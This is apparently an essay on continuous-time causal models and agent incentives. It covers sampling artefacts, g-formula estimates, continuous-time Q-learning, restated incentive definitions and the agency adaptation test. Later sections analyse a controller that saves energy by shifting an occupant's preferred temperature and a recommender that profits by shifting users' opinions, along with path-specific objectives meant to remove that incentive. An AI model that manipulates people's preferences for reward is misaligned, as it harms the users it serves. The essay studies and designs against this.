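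An earlier version of the theory, *Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (Boeken and Mooij, 2024), already used whole paths as nodes, but it assumed that a single probability-zero set of exceptional noise paths covers every intervention. SDE theory guarantees only that each intervention has such a set, and the sets may differ. Because there are uncountably many interventions, the union of these sets may have positive probability. The newer paper assumes only the weaker guarantee and proves the results again.

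Boeken and Mooij conjecture that the do-calculus also holds with d-separation for the noisy systems above, but have not proved it. Until someone does, the rules cannot simplify anything about two processes in the same loop, such as the room and its heater. Boeken and Mooij also have not shown that the d-separation result still holds when the analyst removes hidden processes from the model. Their conditions for a unique solution include the Lipschitz condition, which excludes the two-setting thermostat.

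Splitting time into intervals helps with feedback loops. If we split it at one hour, for example, the first and second hours are no longer in the same loop. Once we know the temperature and heater setting at exactly one hour, we can learn nothing more about the second hour from the first.

Splitting time into hours still leaves a problem when predicting the effect of the heater's path in the first hour on the temperature in the second. An analyst would normally adjust for anything that affects both, which includes the temperature in the first hour. But the heater's path in that hour also affects that temperature, so adjusting for it removes part of the effect. Leaving it out mixes in the temperature's influence on the heater. Shorter intervals reduce this problem, and the shortest practical interval is the time between measurements.

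### What a coarse time step adds to the graph

In practice, people often draw graphs from measurements taken at regular intervals. Suppose a boiler heats a radiator, which heats a room. For this example only, let X, Y and Z be their temperatures, measured from normal:

dX = −X dt + noise

dY = (X − Y) dt + noise

dZ = (Y − Z) dt + noise

All rates are 1 per hour. The boiler does not affect the room directly, so there is no arrow from X to Z.

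An analyst records all three temperatures at intervals of Δ hours and predicts each reading from the previous three. Write A for the matrix of the rates in these equations. The coefficients of the best prediction are then the entries of the matrix exponential

e^(AΔ) = I + AΔ + A²Δ²/2 + …

The term with A² includes influences that pass through two arrows in succession. It gives X a coefficient in the prediction of Z:

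| Interval Δ | X → Y, Δe^(−Δ) | X → Z, Δ²e^(−Δ)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 hours | 0.090 | 0.0045 |
| 1 hour | 0.368 | 0.184 |
| 2 hours | 0.271 | 0.271 |
| 3 hours | 0.149 | 0.224 |

With hourly readings, the false arrow from boiler to room is half as strong as the real one from boiler to radiator. With readings every three hours, the false arrow is stronger than the real one. It appears even though the analyst includes the radiator's last reading in the prediction, because the boiler keeps heating the radiator after that reading and some of the heat reaches the room before the next one.

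Shorter intervals help, but no interval removes the false arrow. Given enough data, a test for whether an arrow exists would detect it at any interval length. The size of the coefficients is more informative, because as the interval shrinks, the real coefficient divided by the interval approaches 1 and the false one divided by the interval approaches 0, which are the values in the equations.

Ryan and Hamaker (2021), in *Time to Intervene*, show how this can affect a practical decision. Clinical psychologists ask patients to rate their feelings several times a day, build a network from the coefficients, and look for the most influential feeling to treat. Ryan and Hamaker construct a system of stress, anxiety, self-consciousness and physical discomfort. Stress has no direct effect on discomfort, but anxiety lowers it directly, at a rate of 7.3 per hour.

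With hourly measurements, both stress and anxiety appear to raise discomfort slightly. With half-hourly measurements, both appear to lower it strongly. The best target for treatment also changes. By a common measure of a variable's total influence, discomfort ranks first (0.555) and anxiety last (−0.071) in the hourly network, but anxiety ranks first in the half-hourly network. Both networks correctly describe the same system, but it is a mistake to read their arrows as direct effects. Each arrow represents the total effect over all the routes an influence can take between measurements.

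To isolate a direct effect over an hour, Ryan and Hamaker change one variable at the start and hold the intermediate ones fixed for the whole hour. In the heating example, holding the radiator's temperature constant correctly reduces the boiler's effect on the room to zero.

Boeken and Mooij prove that, assuming there are no hidden common causes and the graph accounts for every independence in the data, the history of one process helps predict the later trajectory of another if and only if a directed path leads from the first to the second. Here, "helps predict" means improving on a prediction that already uses all the other histories, including the second process's own. An arrow between measurements in the sampled graph is therefore better evidence that one process affects another by some route than that it does so directly.

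Sampling can also destroy independencies. The boiler and the room are independent given the radiator's complete path, but not given only its hourly readings. Aalen (2016) concludes from simple models of this kind that the mechanism behind an effect has to be continuous in time, and that discrete observations typically obscure it.

### Predicting an intervention from sampled data

Suppose the room with the slow, noisy heater starts one degree too warm, with the heater at its usual setting, and someone holds the heater at that setting for an hour. As before, the mean excess at the end of the hour is 0.368 degrees.

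An analyst who has only records of ordinary operation could estimate this with the g-formula, a standard method in epidemiology for treatments that change over time. It predicts the next temperature from the current temperature and heater setting, replaces the setting with the planned one, and repeats this until the end of the hour. With unlimited data, it gives:

| Interval between readings | Estimated mean excess after an hour |
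|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.110 |
| 30 minutes | 0.181 |
| 15 minutes | 0.245 |
| 1 minute | 0.356 |
| True value | 0.368 |

The hourly estimate is far too low because it measures a different effect. The controller keeps adjusting the heater between readings, so the records show what happens when the heater starts the hour at its usual setting and then responds to the warm room. No amount of hourly data can correct this.

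Sun and Crawford (2023), in *The role of discretization scales in causal inference with continuous-time treatment*, divide the error of such estimates into a part that disappears as readings become more frequent and a part that remains. They prove that, for a linear SDE with one treatment and one outcome, the g-formula has only the first part. A simpler method, which adjusts once for the recorded history, also has the error that remains. As readings become more frequent, its estimate converges to the mean under ordinary operation, which is 0.110 in this example.

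Two assumptions fail when the treatment changes continuously. The first is that a list of settings at the recorded times fully specifies the treatment. It fails because many different paths pass through the same points. The second is that the treatment and the outcome have no hidden common cause. It fails because what happens between readings can affect both the later treatment and the outcome.

For analysts who cannot measure more often, Sun and Crawford also suggest discarding every second reading, repeating the analysis, and seeing how much the estimate changes. They divide the distance between zero and the nearer end of the confidence interval by this change, and treat a small ratio as a warning.

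The change is a useful estimate of the remaining error only when the readings are already fairly frequent. With one-minute readings, discarding half of them changes the room estimate by 0.011, and the true error is 0.012. With 15-minute readings, the change is 0.064, only about half of the true error of 0.123. Sun and Crawford describe the measure as heuristic, and their proof that the error vanishes covers only linear systems.

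### A controller that acts once a minute

Discrete graphs can still suit AI systems, because these run on digital computers, which act on a clock. A controller might read the temperature at noon, choose a heater setting, and keep that setting until 12:01. Its decisions are then separate events, even though the room changes continuously, and the one-minute interval between them is a property of the controller.

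For the room with a heater that responds immediately, the discrete model is exact. Let X_k and U_k be the temperature and the heater setting at minute k. Since U stays constant for the minute, the equation for the temperature gives

X_(k+1) = e^(−1/60) X_k + (1 − e^(−1/60)) U_k + noise

with independent noise each minute. If someone holds U at 0 for 60 minutes, the mean excess shrinks by a factor of exactly e^(−1), as in continuous time. The discomfort and effort during each minute can be a utility node with arrows from X_k and U_k. The graph has no loops and a definite decision in every minute.

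Epidemiologists rely on the same idea. Sun and Crawford note that Hernán and colleagues assume that observation times coincide with the times when a treatment might change. If so, nobody changes the treatment between observations, so a list of its settings at those times fully describes it.

If the controller holds its setting constant for a minute at a time, the best rule is U = −0.984X and the average cost is 0.336 per hour, only slightly above the 0.333 for continuous control. If it holds the setting for an hour, the best rule is U = −0.44X and the cost is 0.438. The hourly controller has to respond less strongly to X because it can't correct its setting until the hour ends.

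This is a good argument for keeping discrete graphs, but it depends on there being a single controller, a simple room and records of every tick.

Readings may be stored less often than the controller acts. Suppose the controller follows U = −X each minute, with a small random variation, but the building stores only one reading an hour. Applied to these records, the g-formula would predict that holding the heater at its usual setting for an hour leaves a mean excess of 0.135. The true value is 0.368, and leaving the controller on gives 0.133. An auditor would therefore conclude from them that disconnecting the controller makes almost no difference.

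One variable may also affect another through an intermediate variable within a single time step. Suppose a radiator sits between the heater and the room, with both rates equal to 1 per hour as before. If the controller raises its setting by one unit for a one-minute step, the radiator warms by 0.0165 degrees and the room by 0.00014 degrees. Over a one-hour step, the figures are 0.63 and 0.26. All of the room's warming comes through the radiator, but a graph with one node per variable per time step needs an arrow from the decision straight to the room's next temperature. The criterion for an instrumental control incentive depends on which variables lie on the path from decision to utility, so this misleading arrow can affect what the graph seems to show about the controller's incentives.

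Other people and machines may not act on the same schedule. A second controller may act every 61 seconds, and an occupant can open a window at any time. A modeller can add nodes to the graph at the times when the second controller acts, but cannot do the same for the occupant, because nobody knows in advance when the occupant will act.

Finally, the argument does not apply to a controller without a clock, or to one whose clock is much faster than the analyst's. Consider the rule U = −3X, which uses too much effort but keeps the room stable in continuous time. If an analyst models it as acting once an hour, each deviation becomes −1.53 times as large by the next tick, because the heater keeps overcorrecting. The model predicts ever larger temperature swings, although the real room is steady. The model is stable only if the ticks are shorter than about 42 minutes.

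Even when the discrete graph is exact, it may not best describe what a controller does. Replacing the one-minute clock with a one-second clock hardly changes the room's behaviour, but it gives the controller 60 times as many decisions, each with about a sixtieth of the effect.

### Learned models and the observation schedule

A world model learned from data must also handle the gaps between observations. Thumm and colleagues require that the probabilities of a model's paths not depend on when the paths are observed, and they sort models into three kinds. Some are explicitly discrete. Others contain an SDE but advance it one step per observation, which makes them discrete in effect. The third kind solves the SDE on a fine grid chosen independently of the observation times, and only this kind meets the criterion.

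The difference affects a model's causal content as well as its accuracy. Suppose a model of the second kind learns from hourly readings of the boiler, radiator and room. It can reproduce the hourly averages only by giving the boiler a direct effect on the room of 0.184 per hour, though the true equations have none. It would also put the boiler's effect on the radiator at 0.368 per hour instead of 1. A planner using this model would predict that the boiler warms the room even if someone held the radiator at its normal temperature. A model of the third kind can fit the same readings with the correct equations.

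Thumm and colleagues tested the fine grid on networks that learn from many simulated systems and then make predictions about new ones without retraining. The systems had random causal graphs, with either linear mechanisms or small neural networks as mechanisms. The tests varied how the network received information about the observation times. The fine grid did better in all eight comparisons, and its advantage grew as the test observations became more closely spaced. Giving the network timing information helped only when the model took one step per observation. These results are fairly good evidence for the method in simulation, although the eight comparisons cover only two families of systems. Thumm and colleagues offer only a preliminary procedure for testing the method on real data about drugs in the body and physical systems.

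An operator can partly check the criterion without touching the building. The operator has the model predict the temperature an hour ahead, once directly and once with an extra reading at the half-hour. The model fails if the two predictions give different probabilities after the second is averaged over the possible half-hour readings.

A model can pass this test and still be causally wrong. For example, a model trained only on the room under U = −X can produce consistent results on any observation schedule while attributing the heater's share of the cooling to the walls.

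## Restating incentives when no single moment matters

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if changing that variable through its decision would change its expected utility. The heated room's controller acts continuously instead of making separate decisions, and an action that lasts only an instant has no effect. The value function from the first section shows how fast an action's effect shrinks to zero as the action gets shorter, and what is left that a definition can use.

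### What one action is worth

Suppose the room is one degree too warm, X = 1, so the best controller sets U = −1. The heater instead stays at its usual setting, U = 0, for h hours, and then the controller resumes. The bracket in the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation is zero for the best setting. For any other setting u, it gives the rate at which extra cost builds up:

q(x, u) = x² + u²/3 − λ + V′(x)(−x + u) + ½V″(x)

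Putting in λ = 1/3 and V(x) = x²/3 gives

q(x, u) = x² + u²/3 − 1/3 − 2x²/3 + 2xu/3 + 1/3 = (x + u)²/3

At x = 1 and u = 0 this is 1/3 per hour, so a short lapse costs about h/3, or 0.0056 for a minute. The rate changes a little as the temperature moves, and the exact cost is h/6 + (1 − e^(−2h))/12:

| Time at U = 0 | Extra cost | Extra cost divided by time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.239 | 0.239 |
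| 1 minute | 0.0055 | 0.331 |
| 1 second | 0.00009 | 0.333 |
| An instant | 0 | undefined |

If we apply the discrete definition literally to a decision at one instant, the controller has no instrumental control incentive over anything, not even the temperature.

This problem also arises in reinforcement learning, where many methods estimate an action value, the expected total reward from taking one action now and following a given policy afterwards. Leemon Baird noticed in the early 1990s that the values of different actions become indistinguishable as the time step shrinks. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) proved that, in smooth systems without noise, the action value differs from the value of following the policy by an amount proportional to the time step, so in the limit action values no longer rank the actions.

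Learning suffers well before the limit. A learner whose estimates for the room are off by 0.001 can still tell a minute at U = 0 from a minute at U = −1, but over a second the error is more than ten times the difference between the two.

A single moment can still matter where the value function jumps. Tallec and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can swing straight up from some positions but must first swing back and forth from others. Even a very short push can matter on the boundary between these two sets of positions.

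In *q-Learning in Continuous Time*, Jia and Zhou (2022) tested the collapse on a problem similar to the room. A noisy state drifts back toward zero, the costs are quadratic, and the action sets the strength of the noise. They ran three methods 100 times each with time steps of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Ordinary Q-learning, which learns action values, got much worse as the steps shrank. With steps of 0.01, it hardly improved over 100,000 units of time. The other two methods, including their own, did about equally well at every step size.

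Small steps do not always cause failure, though. On an investment problem in the same paper, Q-learning gave nearly the same results with 25, 250 and 2,500 steps a year. In one simulated market, its Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, were 1.580, 1.581 and 1.582.

To fix this, Baird subtracted the policy's own value from the action value and divided by the time step. Tallec and colleagues prove that this ratio has a limit and that the limit still carries information about actions, because if another policy is strictly better, its action has a positive advantage in at least one state. Jia and Zhou define the limit directly in continuous time, for systems with noise and for long-run average rewards, and call it the q-function. In the room example, it equals the (x + u)²/3 derived above, apart from the sign. *Regret of exploratory policy improvement and q-learning* (2024) reports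 that an erratum later restated and reproved their results on learning this function. This doesn't affect the room's formula, which follows from the HJB equation alone.

Dividing an action's effect by the time step keeps the average from vanishing as the step shrinks, but it also magnifies the noise. The resulting rate is well defined but hard to measure with very short actions. Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024), in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, simulate an agent that can stay where it is or move with a drift of 10 plus Brownian noise. Its reward at each moment is its position, and the run lasts 10 units of time. Moving for the first 0.001 units and then staying put adds 0.1 to the total reward on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. Dividing by 0.001 turns these into 100 and about 300. With shorter steps, the average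 stays at 100 and the standard deviation grows without limit. In their option-trading tests, a method that divided by the square root of the step instead did best at all but the two lowest trading frequencies.

### Three ways to restate an incentive

Nobody seems to have published a continuous-time version of the incentive definitions, so the versions that follow are new constructions from published parts.

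One option is to define the incentive as a rate. The heater affects cost through the temperature and through effort. Split the decision into two copies, as in the original definition. Let the copy that warms the room change to u, and leave the copy that pays for effort at −x. Only the drift term changes, and the cost through the temperature rises at

V′(x)(u + x) = 2x(x + u)/3

At x = 1 and u = 0 this is 2/3 per hour. The saved effort is worth 1/3 per hour, which leaves the net loss of 1/3.

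These two parts need to be separated because they almost cancel for small changes near the optimum. Setting the heater to −0.9 instead of −1 raises the loss by only 0.003 per hour in total, but by 0.067 per hour through the temperature. An analyst who looked only at the total would conclude that the controller had little incentive to control the temperature.

The definition of an incentive has to use the whole future path of the temperature, not its value one tick later. In the last section's example, a heater warms a room through a radiator. If we divide the warming after one tick by the tick's length and shrink the tick, the result approaches 1 for the radiator but 0 for the room, as if the room's temperature were of no use to the controller. But the extra heat does reach the room over the following hours. The room's warming peaks after about an hour and adds up to one degree-hour for each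 hour of extra heating, so the effect on the whole path has a finite, nonzero rate.

The definition also requires a set of observations that occurs with positive probability. The probability that the room is exactly one degree too warm is zero, so a continuous version needs a range, such as 0.9 to 1.1 degrees too warm.

A second option, which Everitt and colleagues allow, is to treat the whole policy as the decision. Switching permanently from U = −X to U = 0 raises the temperature variance from 1/4 to 1/2, which would add 1/4 per hour to the cost if effort stayed the same. The saved effort takes off 1/12, so the net increase is 1/6. This is also the average of q over the temperatures that the uncontrolled room visits, since q is then X²/3 and X² averages 1/2. Any policy's extra cost is likewise the average of q over the temperatures visited under that policy, so lapses that are negligible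 one at a time can add up to a large loss.

The third option is to use an interval of stated length. *Causal identification for continuous-time stochastic processes* (Sun and Crawford, 2022) defines treatment effects this way, comparing one planned path of treatment with a baseline path over the whole study. If the heater stays at U = 0 for an hour, starting from X = 1, the cost through the temperature rises by 0.383. Of this, 0.282 is discomfort during the hour and 0.101 comes later. The saved effort offsets 0.145 of the rise, which gives the net 0.239 in the first table.

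Response incentives compare decisions rather than utilities, so they fail for a different reason. If someone pushes the temperature up by one degree, the controller immediately lowers U by one, however short the ticks are. But a response incentive requires every optimal policy to respond. A controller that follows U = −X except at exactly noon, when it always sets U = 0, has the same cost as the best controller, so it is also optimal even though it ignores the temperature at noon. We could make the same exception at any other instant, so the agent has no response incentive at any instant. Requiring a response that lasts for some positive length of time fixes this.

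| Version | Control incentive over the temperature | Response incentive to the temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Rate, at X = 1 | 2/3 per hour, for U = 0 instead of −1 | setting falls by 1 per degree |
| One hour, from X = 1 | 0.383, for U = 0 throughout | average setting falls by 0.43 after a push of 1 degree |
| Whole policy | 1/4 per hour, for U = 0 instead of U = −X | ignoring the temperature costs at least 1/6 per hour |

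The results of all three restatements converge as the ticks shrink. The rate is the most informative because it shows where and when the controller has a reason to act, but it requires the value function. The whole-policy version is the simplest, but it cannot assign an incentive to any particular time.

The interval version is the easiest to test. If an experimenter already knows V well enough to assign a value to the final temperature, detecting the net loss at two standard errors takes about 50 hour-long trials with the controller and 50 without. With one-minute lapses it takes about 1,900 of each, and with one-second lapses about 115,000. Picking a random setting at every tick does not have the same effect as holding one setting. Tallec and colleagues prove that, as the ticks shrink, such random actions average out and the system behaves as if it received their mean.

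An interval version must specify how long the action lasts and how long its consequences count. The figure of 0.383 includes all consequences, however late. Counting only those within the hour would give 0.282. The difference can be far larger for slower variables.

### Everything in a loop looks like a target

In a graph with one decision and no loops, a variable cannot meet the criteria for both a response incentive and a control incentive. The first requires a path from the variable to the decision, and the second requires a path from the decision to the variable. Every variable in a feedback loop with the decision has both paths.

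To see what this hides, give the room an occupant who slowly gets used to the temperature. Let P be the temperature the occupant likes best, measured from the usual target, and let the discomfort be (X − P)². The preference follows

dP/dt = ε(X − P)

where ε is small. The controller knows P and uses it to set the heater. The heater affects the temperature, the temperature affects the preference, and both affect the heater and the cost. By the path criteria, the controller may have incentives to control and to respond to the temperature and the preference alike.

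The criteria can still rule out incentives over variables outside the loop. The heater does not affect the outdoor weather, so the controller has no control incentive over it. The controller also has no control incentive over an energy meter whose reading affects nothing else. Boeken and Mooij show that intervening on one variable has no effect on another if no directed path runs from the first to the second, which supports applying the criteria to a graph with cycles.

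Splitting time into intervals restores the order of events. If the decision is the heater's path in the second hour, the temperature in the first hour is something to respond to and the temperature in the third is something to control. But this method also marks the later preference as something to control, so it does not show which of the two the controller has a substantial reason to influence.

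For that we need numbers. Suppose the occupant likes the room 2 degrees above the usual target. To hold it m degrees above, the heater must run at U = m on average. If the controller treats the preference as fixed, it minimises (m − P)² + m²/3, which gives m = 3P/4, or 1.5 degrees. A controller that also counts its influence on the occupant does something else. When ε is small, the long-run cost of a preference P is close to P²/(3ε), whose slope is 2P/(3ε), so it minimises

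(m − P)² + m²/3 + (2P/(3ε)) × ε(m − P)

The minimum is at m = P/2, so the controller holds the room only 1 degree above the target. It saves energy by changing the occupant's preference, which falls by half in 58 days instead of 116 if ε is 0.001 per hour.

At that point, one extra degree for an hour would reduce discomfort by 2, but add 2/3 in effort and another 4/3 by keeping the preference high. The 4/3 does not depend on ε, because an occupant who adapts more slowly changes less but stays changed for longer, and the two effects cancel. A weak arrow can therefore create a strong incentive. If the analyst counted consequences for only an hour, the 4/3 would shrink to 0.001, and the controller would seem to have no incentive to influence the occupant.

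Quantitative incentives restore the distinction that the loop removes, as long as they include consequences over a long enough period. But using them requires knowing the equations, while the graphical criteria require only the arrows.

### A recommender that should not profit from shifting opinions

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, look for a way to train an agent so that it gains nothing from such changes. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy for a motivated agent to do harm there. A person's political beliefs are an example. Penalising the wrong beliefs would require someone to decide which ones are right, so Farquhar et al. remove the incentive to influence beliefs at all.

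The path-specific objective compares an action with a default action. The delicate part of the world develops as it would have under the default, while everything else responds to the agent's actual action. The designer also has to assume a policy for the agent's later actions. The agent then maximises the reward it would get in this mixed world.

A small continuous-time recommender shows what this does. Let Z be the shift in a user's opinion, S the user's loyalty to the service, u the heat of the posts and v the quality of the service. Time is in days:

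dZ/dt = −Z + u + S/2

dS/dt = −S + v

clicks per day = 10 + 2Z + 2S − u² − v²

A unit of opinion shift fades at a rate of 1 per day and brings 2 extra clicks in total. A unit of loyalty brings 2 clicks directly and 1 more by shifting opinion. The system therefore chooses u to maximise 2u − u² and v to maximise 3v − v².

| Paths that count toward the objective | Heat u | Quality v | Long-run opinion shift | Clicks per day |
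|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 13.25 |
| All except the direct effect of posts on opinion | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 12.25 |
| None that pass through opinion | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 12 |

In the middle row, the system still invests extra in loyalty because loyal users become more extreme. Farquhar and colleagues therefore cut the arrows into the delicate state from both the agent's actions and the rest of the world.

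The ordinary recommender also shows why applying a threshold to each decision separately would be a poor safeguard. If it chose a new post every minute, the direct effect of each choice on opinion would be worth 0.0014 clicks. A rule that ignored incentives below 0.01 clicks would allow every choice, even though the choices and the loyalty they build together shift the user's opinion by 1.75.

Opinion still shifts by 0.5 when every path through opinion is cut, because good service makes users loyal and loyalty changes their views. Farquhar and colleagues found something similar in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users grew fonder of whatever they saw. They tried three baselines for the users' preferences: what a random recommender would produce, a simple forecast, and the preferences at the start. All three slowed the drift in preferences without much loss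 of accuracy, but none stopped it, and even a completely random recommender caused some drift. Their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely do harm.

The occupant's preference P is not stable in this sense. A controller that ignores its influence on P holds the room at 3P/4, and P still falls, though only half as fast.

### When the paths cross

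Quality affects clicks through loyalty directly, and also through loyalty and then opinion. To keep the direct path and cut the one through opinion, a designer needs loyalty to have two values at once. Its direct effect on clicks must use its value under the real action, while its effect on opinion must use its value under the default. Farquhar and colleagues note that, because of such variables, experiments cannot determine their objective beyond a single time step.

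Suppose each user sees one of two posts, A or B. Either post makes half the users curious and bores the other half. Curious users adopt a new opinion, and bored users keep their old one. Users click if they are curious and hold the new opinion, or bored and hold the old one, so everyone clicks in every experiment. Now suppose each user had the mood that A would produce and the opinion that B would produce. If each user reacts to both posts in the same way, everyone still clicks. If the users A makes curious are the ones B would bore, nobody clicks. No experiment can distinguish these two cases, because an experimenter can show each user only one post at that moment.

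Writing down an SDE does not settle what would have happened in a particular run under a different policy. Suppose the room's noise changes sign whenever someone runs the heater at U = 1 instead of U = 0. Brownian motion is symmetric, so each policy produces the same probabilities as it would if the noise were shared. The generator is also the same, and by Sokol and Hansen's theorem it determines the distribution that results from every intervention. But the effect of the heater within a single run is different. If the noise is shared, an hour of extra heating always warms the room by 0.63 degrees. If the noise changes sign, the warming still averages 0.63 degrees but varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.3 degrees.

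A simulator can compute a path-specific objective because its programmer has chosen how to pair the runs, usually by reusing random numbers. The pairing affects the result when the utility depends on how two variables combine, as with mood and opinion, but not in the recommender with loyalty, because clicks are a sum and only averages matter.

The exception for a single time step is not much help in continuous time. Over a step of length h, quality affects opinion through loyalty only in proportion to h², so this crossing path disappears from the one-step effect as h shrinks. When consequences are counted over days, that path accounts for one of the three clicks that a unit of loyalty brings.

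Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* uses a video game to illustrate a further problem with learned models. The game's operator matches a new player against a stronger one who carries an expensive mace. The new player comes to overrate the mace and also learns how to use it. Someone then sets the system to predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the mace had not changed. The system's training data includes no player with the old opinion and the new skill. It may have learned to predict purchases from the skill alone, and so continue to promote the mace. This problem is likely to be common in feedback loops, because the variables nearly always change together.

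Epidemiologists also use an approach called separable effects. They divide a treatment into components that act through different paths, and ask what would happen if a person received one component without the other. A standard example is a cigarette without nicotine. This approach has the advantage that someone could at least imagine carrying out the experiment, since it doesn't require combining one person's responses to two different treatments.

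This works well for the heater, which has one component that warms or cools the room and another that uses energy. An engineer could let the controller run for an hour, count its effort toward the cost as usual, and send its output outdoors. Starting from X = 1, the cost would rise by 0.477. This is more than the 0.383 above because the controller detects that the room is still warm and works harder. The two figures measure slightly different things, but as the interval shrinks, both approach a rate of 2/3 per hour.

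It works less well for the recommender. A designer can vary the heat of the posts separately from the quality of the service to measure the direct effect of heat on opinion. But dividing quality into components does not separate its two paths, because both run through loyalty. To separate them, the designer would have to change how loyalty affects opinion, for example by giving loyal users a more varied selection of posts, and would then be measuring the incentives of a different system.

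## Testing whether a system is an agent

Asking what the room's controller has an incentive to influence assumes that the controller is an agent. Kenton and colleagues check this with the adaptation test, in which they change what a system's actions do and see whether its policy differs once all learning has finished. Because the room never stops running, an experimenter also has to decide how long to wait before checking the policy. The continuous-time version below combines their test with the room's equations.

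### Reversing the heater

Suppose the heater is a heat pump and someone fits its reversing valve the wrong way round. The strength b changes from 1 to −1, and the temperature follows

dX = (−X − U) dt + dW

The controller's rule is U = −kX, where k is the gain. The best gain was 1, and by symmetry it is now −1. Deviations shrink at the closed-loop rate 1 − k.

A fixed controller keeps k = 1, so the rate falls to 0. The heat pump now adds heat to a warm room as fast as the walls lose it. Nothing pulls the temperature back to the target, and its variance grows by 1 per hour. After a day, the room is typically about 5 degrees from the target.

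An adapting controller moves its gain toward −1. Let it do so at speed ε:

k(t) = −1 + 2e^(−εt)

With ε = 0.01 per hour, the temperature variance rises from 0.25 to about 4 after six and a half hours, then settles back to 0.25 as control returns.

### How long to wait

After one hour, this controller's gain has changed by 0.02, and after 500 hours by 1.99. An experimenter who stopped after an hour would probably call the controller fixed, and one who waited three weeks would call it an agent. The verdict therefore needs a stated duration and a stated threshold. A change of size c takes

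T = −ln(1 − c/2)/ε

hours. A reasonable threshold is c = 1, halfway between the old best gain and the new one, which this controller reaches after 69 hours. A negative result only puts a limit on the speed. If the gain has moved by less than 1 after 500 hours, then ε is below 0.0014 per hour, assuming the same form of adaptation.

Every controller with a positive ε would pass a test of unlimited length, so the tester still has to choose how long to wait. A long test may also measure a different system. If a maintenance engineer notices in the second week that the room is hot and reprograms the controller, the gain changes, but the system that adapted includes the engineer.

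Very short tests are unfair even to an excellent learner. Suppose a controller knows everything about the room except whether the heat pump is reversed, and it keeps using U = −X while it finds out. The two possible drifts differ by 2U, so evidence builds up at a rate of 2U² per hour. Over T hours in the reversed room, the natural log of the odds of a reversal rises on average by T² + T/2. Starting from even odds, that average corresponds to odds of about 4.5 to 1 after one hour and 150 to 1 after two. The controller could find out sooner if somebody told it about the change, or if it deliberately used larger settings, which would require extra effort and cause extra discomfort.

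The test can also be dangerous. If the heater is reversed and the controller stays fixed, the equation predicts a typical deviation of 22 degrees after 500 hours. Halving the heater's strength would be safer, but it gives the controller little reason to adapt. Moving from k = 1 to the new best gain of 0.65 lowers the cost from 0.444 to 0.431 per hour, only about 3%, so a system that doesn't adapt may still be an agent.

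### A policy that is also a process

In the original framework, the policy is a mechanism variable and the temperature is an object-level variable, but the gain of a learning controller fits both descriptions.

If the gain is a mechanism, then reversing the heater changed the policy and the system passes the test. But the gain can also be treated as a variable, like the temperature, because it has its own equation, dk/dt = −ε(k + 1) in the reversed room, and an experimenter can push it or hold it still during a run. The policy is then the whole procedure, including the learning, that turns the history into the next setting. Reversing the heater does not change this procedure, so the system fails the test, like the thermostat that responds to an open window.

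*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) makes the second description explicit. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of the world. The framework represents a change in the environment as an intervention, and the planner keeps a joint belief about the current state and about which change has occurred. In the room, the planner would track the probability that the heat pump is reversed, while its rule for choosing settings from temperatures and beliefs could stay the same.

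The master's thesis *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024) raises the same difficulty about people. If we model a person's memory as an ordinary variable, their policy may hardly ever change, because it already specifies how they use what they remember.

The thesis tries to connect a step-by-step description of learning with a causal graph of the finished agent. It adds "update edges", which run from ordinary variables to the mechanisms that learning changes. A second model describes the stable behaviour the system can reach once those mechanisms have converged.

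In the main example, a learner sees a binary signal, chooses a binary action, and receives a reward of 0 or 1. For each signal, it keeps a probability of choosing action 1, which starts at 0.5. After each step, the probability for the current signal moves by 0.05, toward the action just taken if the reward was 1 and away from it if the reward was 0. A parameter r of the environment determines which actions are rewarded. The best action is the opposite of the signal when r is above 0.25 and the same as the signal when r is below 0.25. The converged policy therefore depends on r, which is the arrow that the adaptation test is meant to detect.

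This learner permanently stops updating a probability once it reaches 0 or 1. Changing r before training affects what it learns, but doing so afterwards has no effect. Ånestrand writes that an agent should start adapting again if its environment changes, and by that standard the trained learner is not an agent. Whether the learner counts as an agent therefore depends on when the experimenter changes r, as well as on how long the test lasts.

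Ånestrand considers the speed of adaptation crucial. A system that never adapts is not an agent, and one whose behaviour changes greatly from step to step isn't consistently pursuing anything. The thesis requires full convergence to avoid setting a limit between these extremes, though Ånestrand expects the analysis to remain useful when the changes are small. Ånestrand also describes a system with two learners, only one of which converges. An analyst may then have to treat the other as part of the environment, so the number of agents depends on which quantities the analyst calls mechanisms.

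The formal models use discrete time and finitely many values. They allow an update edge only if its direct influence on the mechanism continues at every later step. In continuous time, this rule does not separate the gain from the temperature, because a push to either has some effect at every later moment, even though one effect fades in hours and the other in days.

### Fast temperature, slow gain

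That difference in speed can restore the line between variable and mechanism. To see how, we need a controller with a definite way of learning. Suppose it adds a test signal p to its setting, which switches very rapidly between +0.5 and −0.5, so that U = −kX + p. It then checks whether the temperature moves with the signal or against it:

dk = ε(4p dX − k dt)

The heater turns p into a drift of bp, and 4p × bp = b because p² is always 1/4. The parts of the drift that do not depend on p cancel as the signal switches back and forth. What remains is

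dk = ε(b − k) dt + 2ε dB

where B is a Brownian motion that comes from the room's disturbances. The gain therefore moves toward b on average, and b happens to be the best gain in both versions of the room. After the reversal, the average gain is exactly −1 + 2e^(−εt).

Mathematicians call this kind of approximation averaging. A slow quantity responds only to the average of the fast ones, while the fast ones behave as if the slow quantity were constant. With ε = 0.01, the gain eventually stays within about 0.14 of −1 most of the time, so it makes sense to call it the controller's rule. For a constant gain, the variance of the temperature would be 1/(2(1 − k)). We can compare this with the true variance, ignoring the small fluctuations in the gain:

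| Hours after the reversal | Gain | True variance | Variance if that gain were constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 2.13 | 12.6 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 1.49 | 1.38 |
| 100 | −0.26 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

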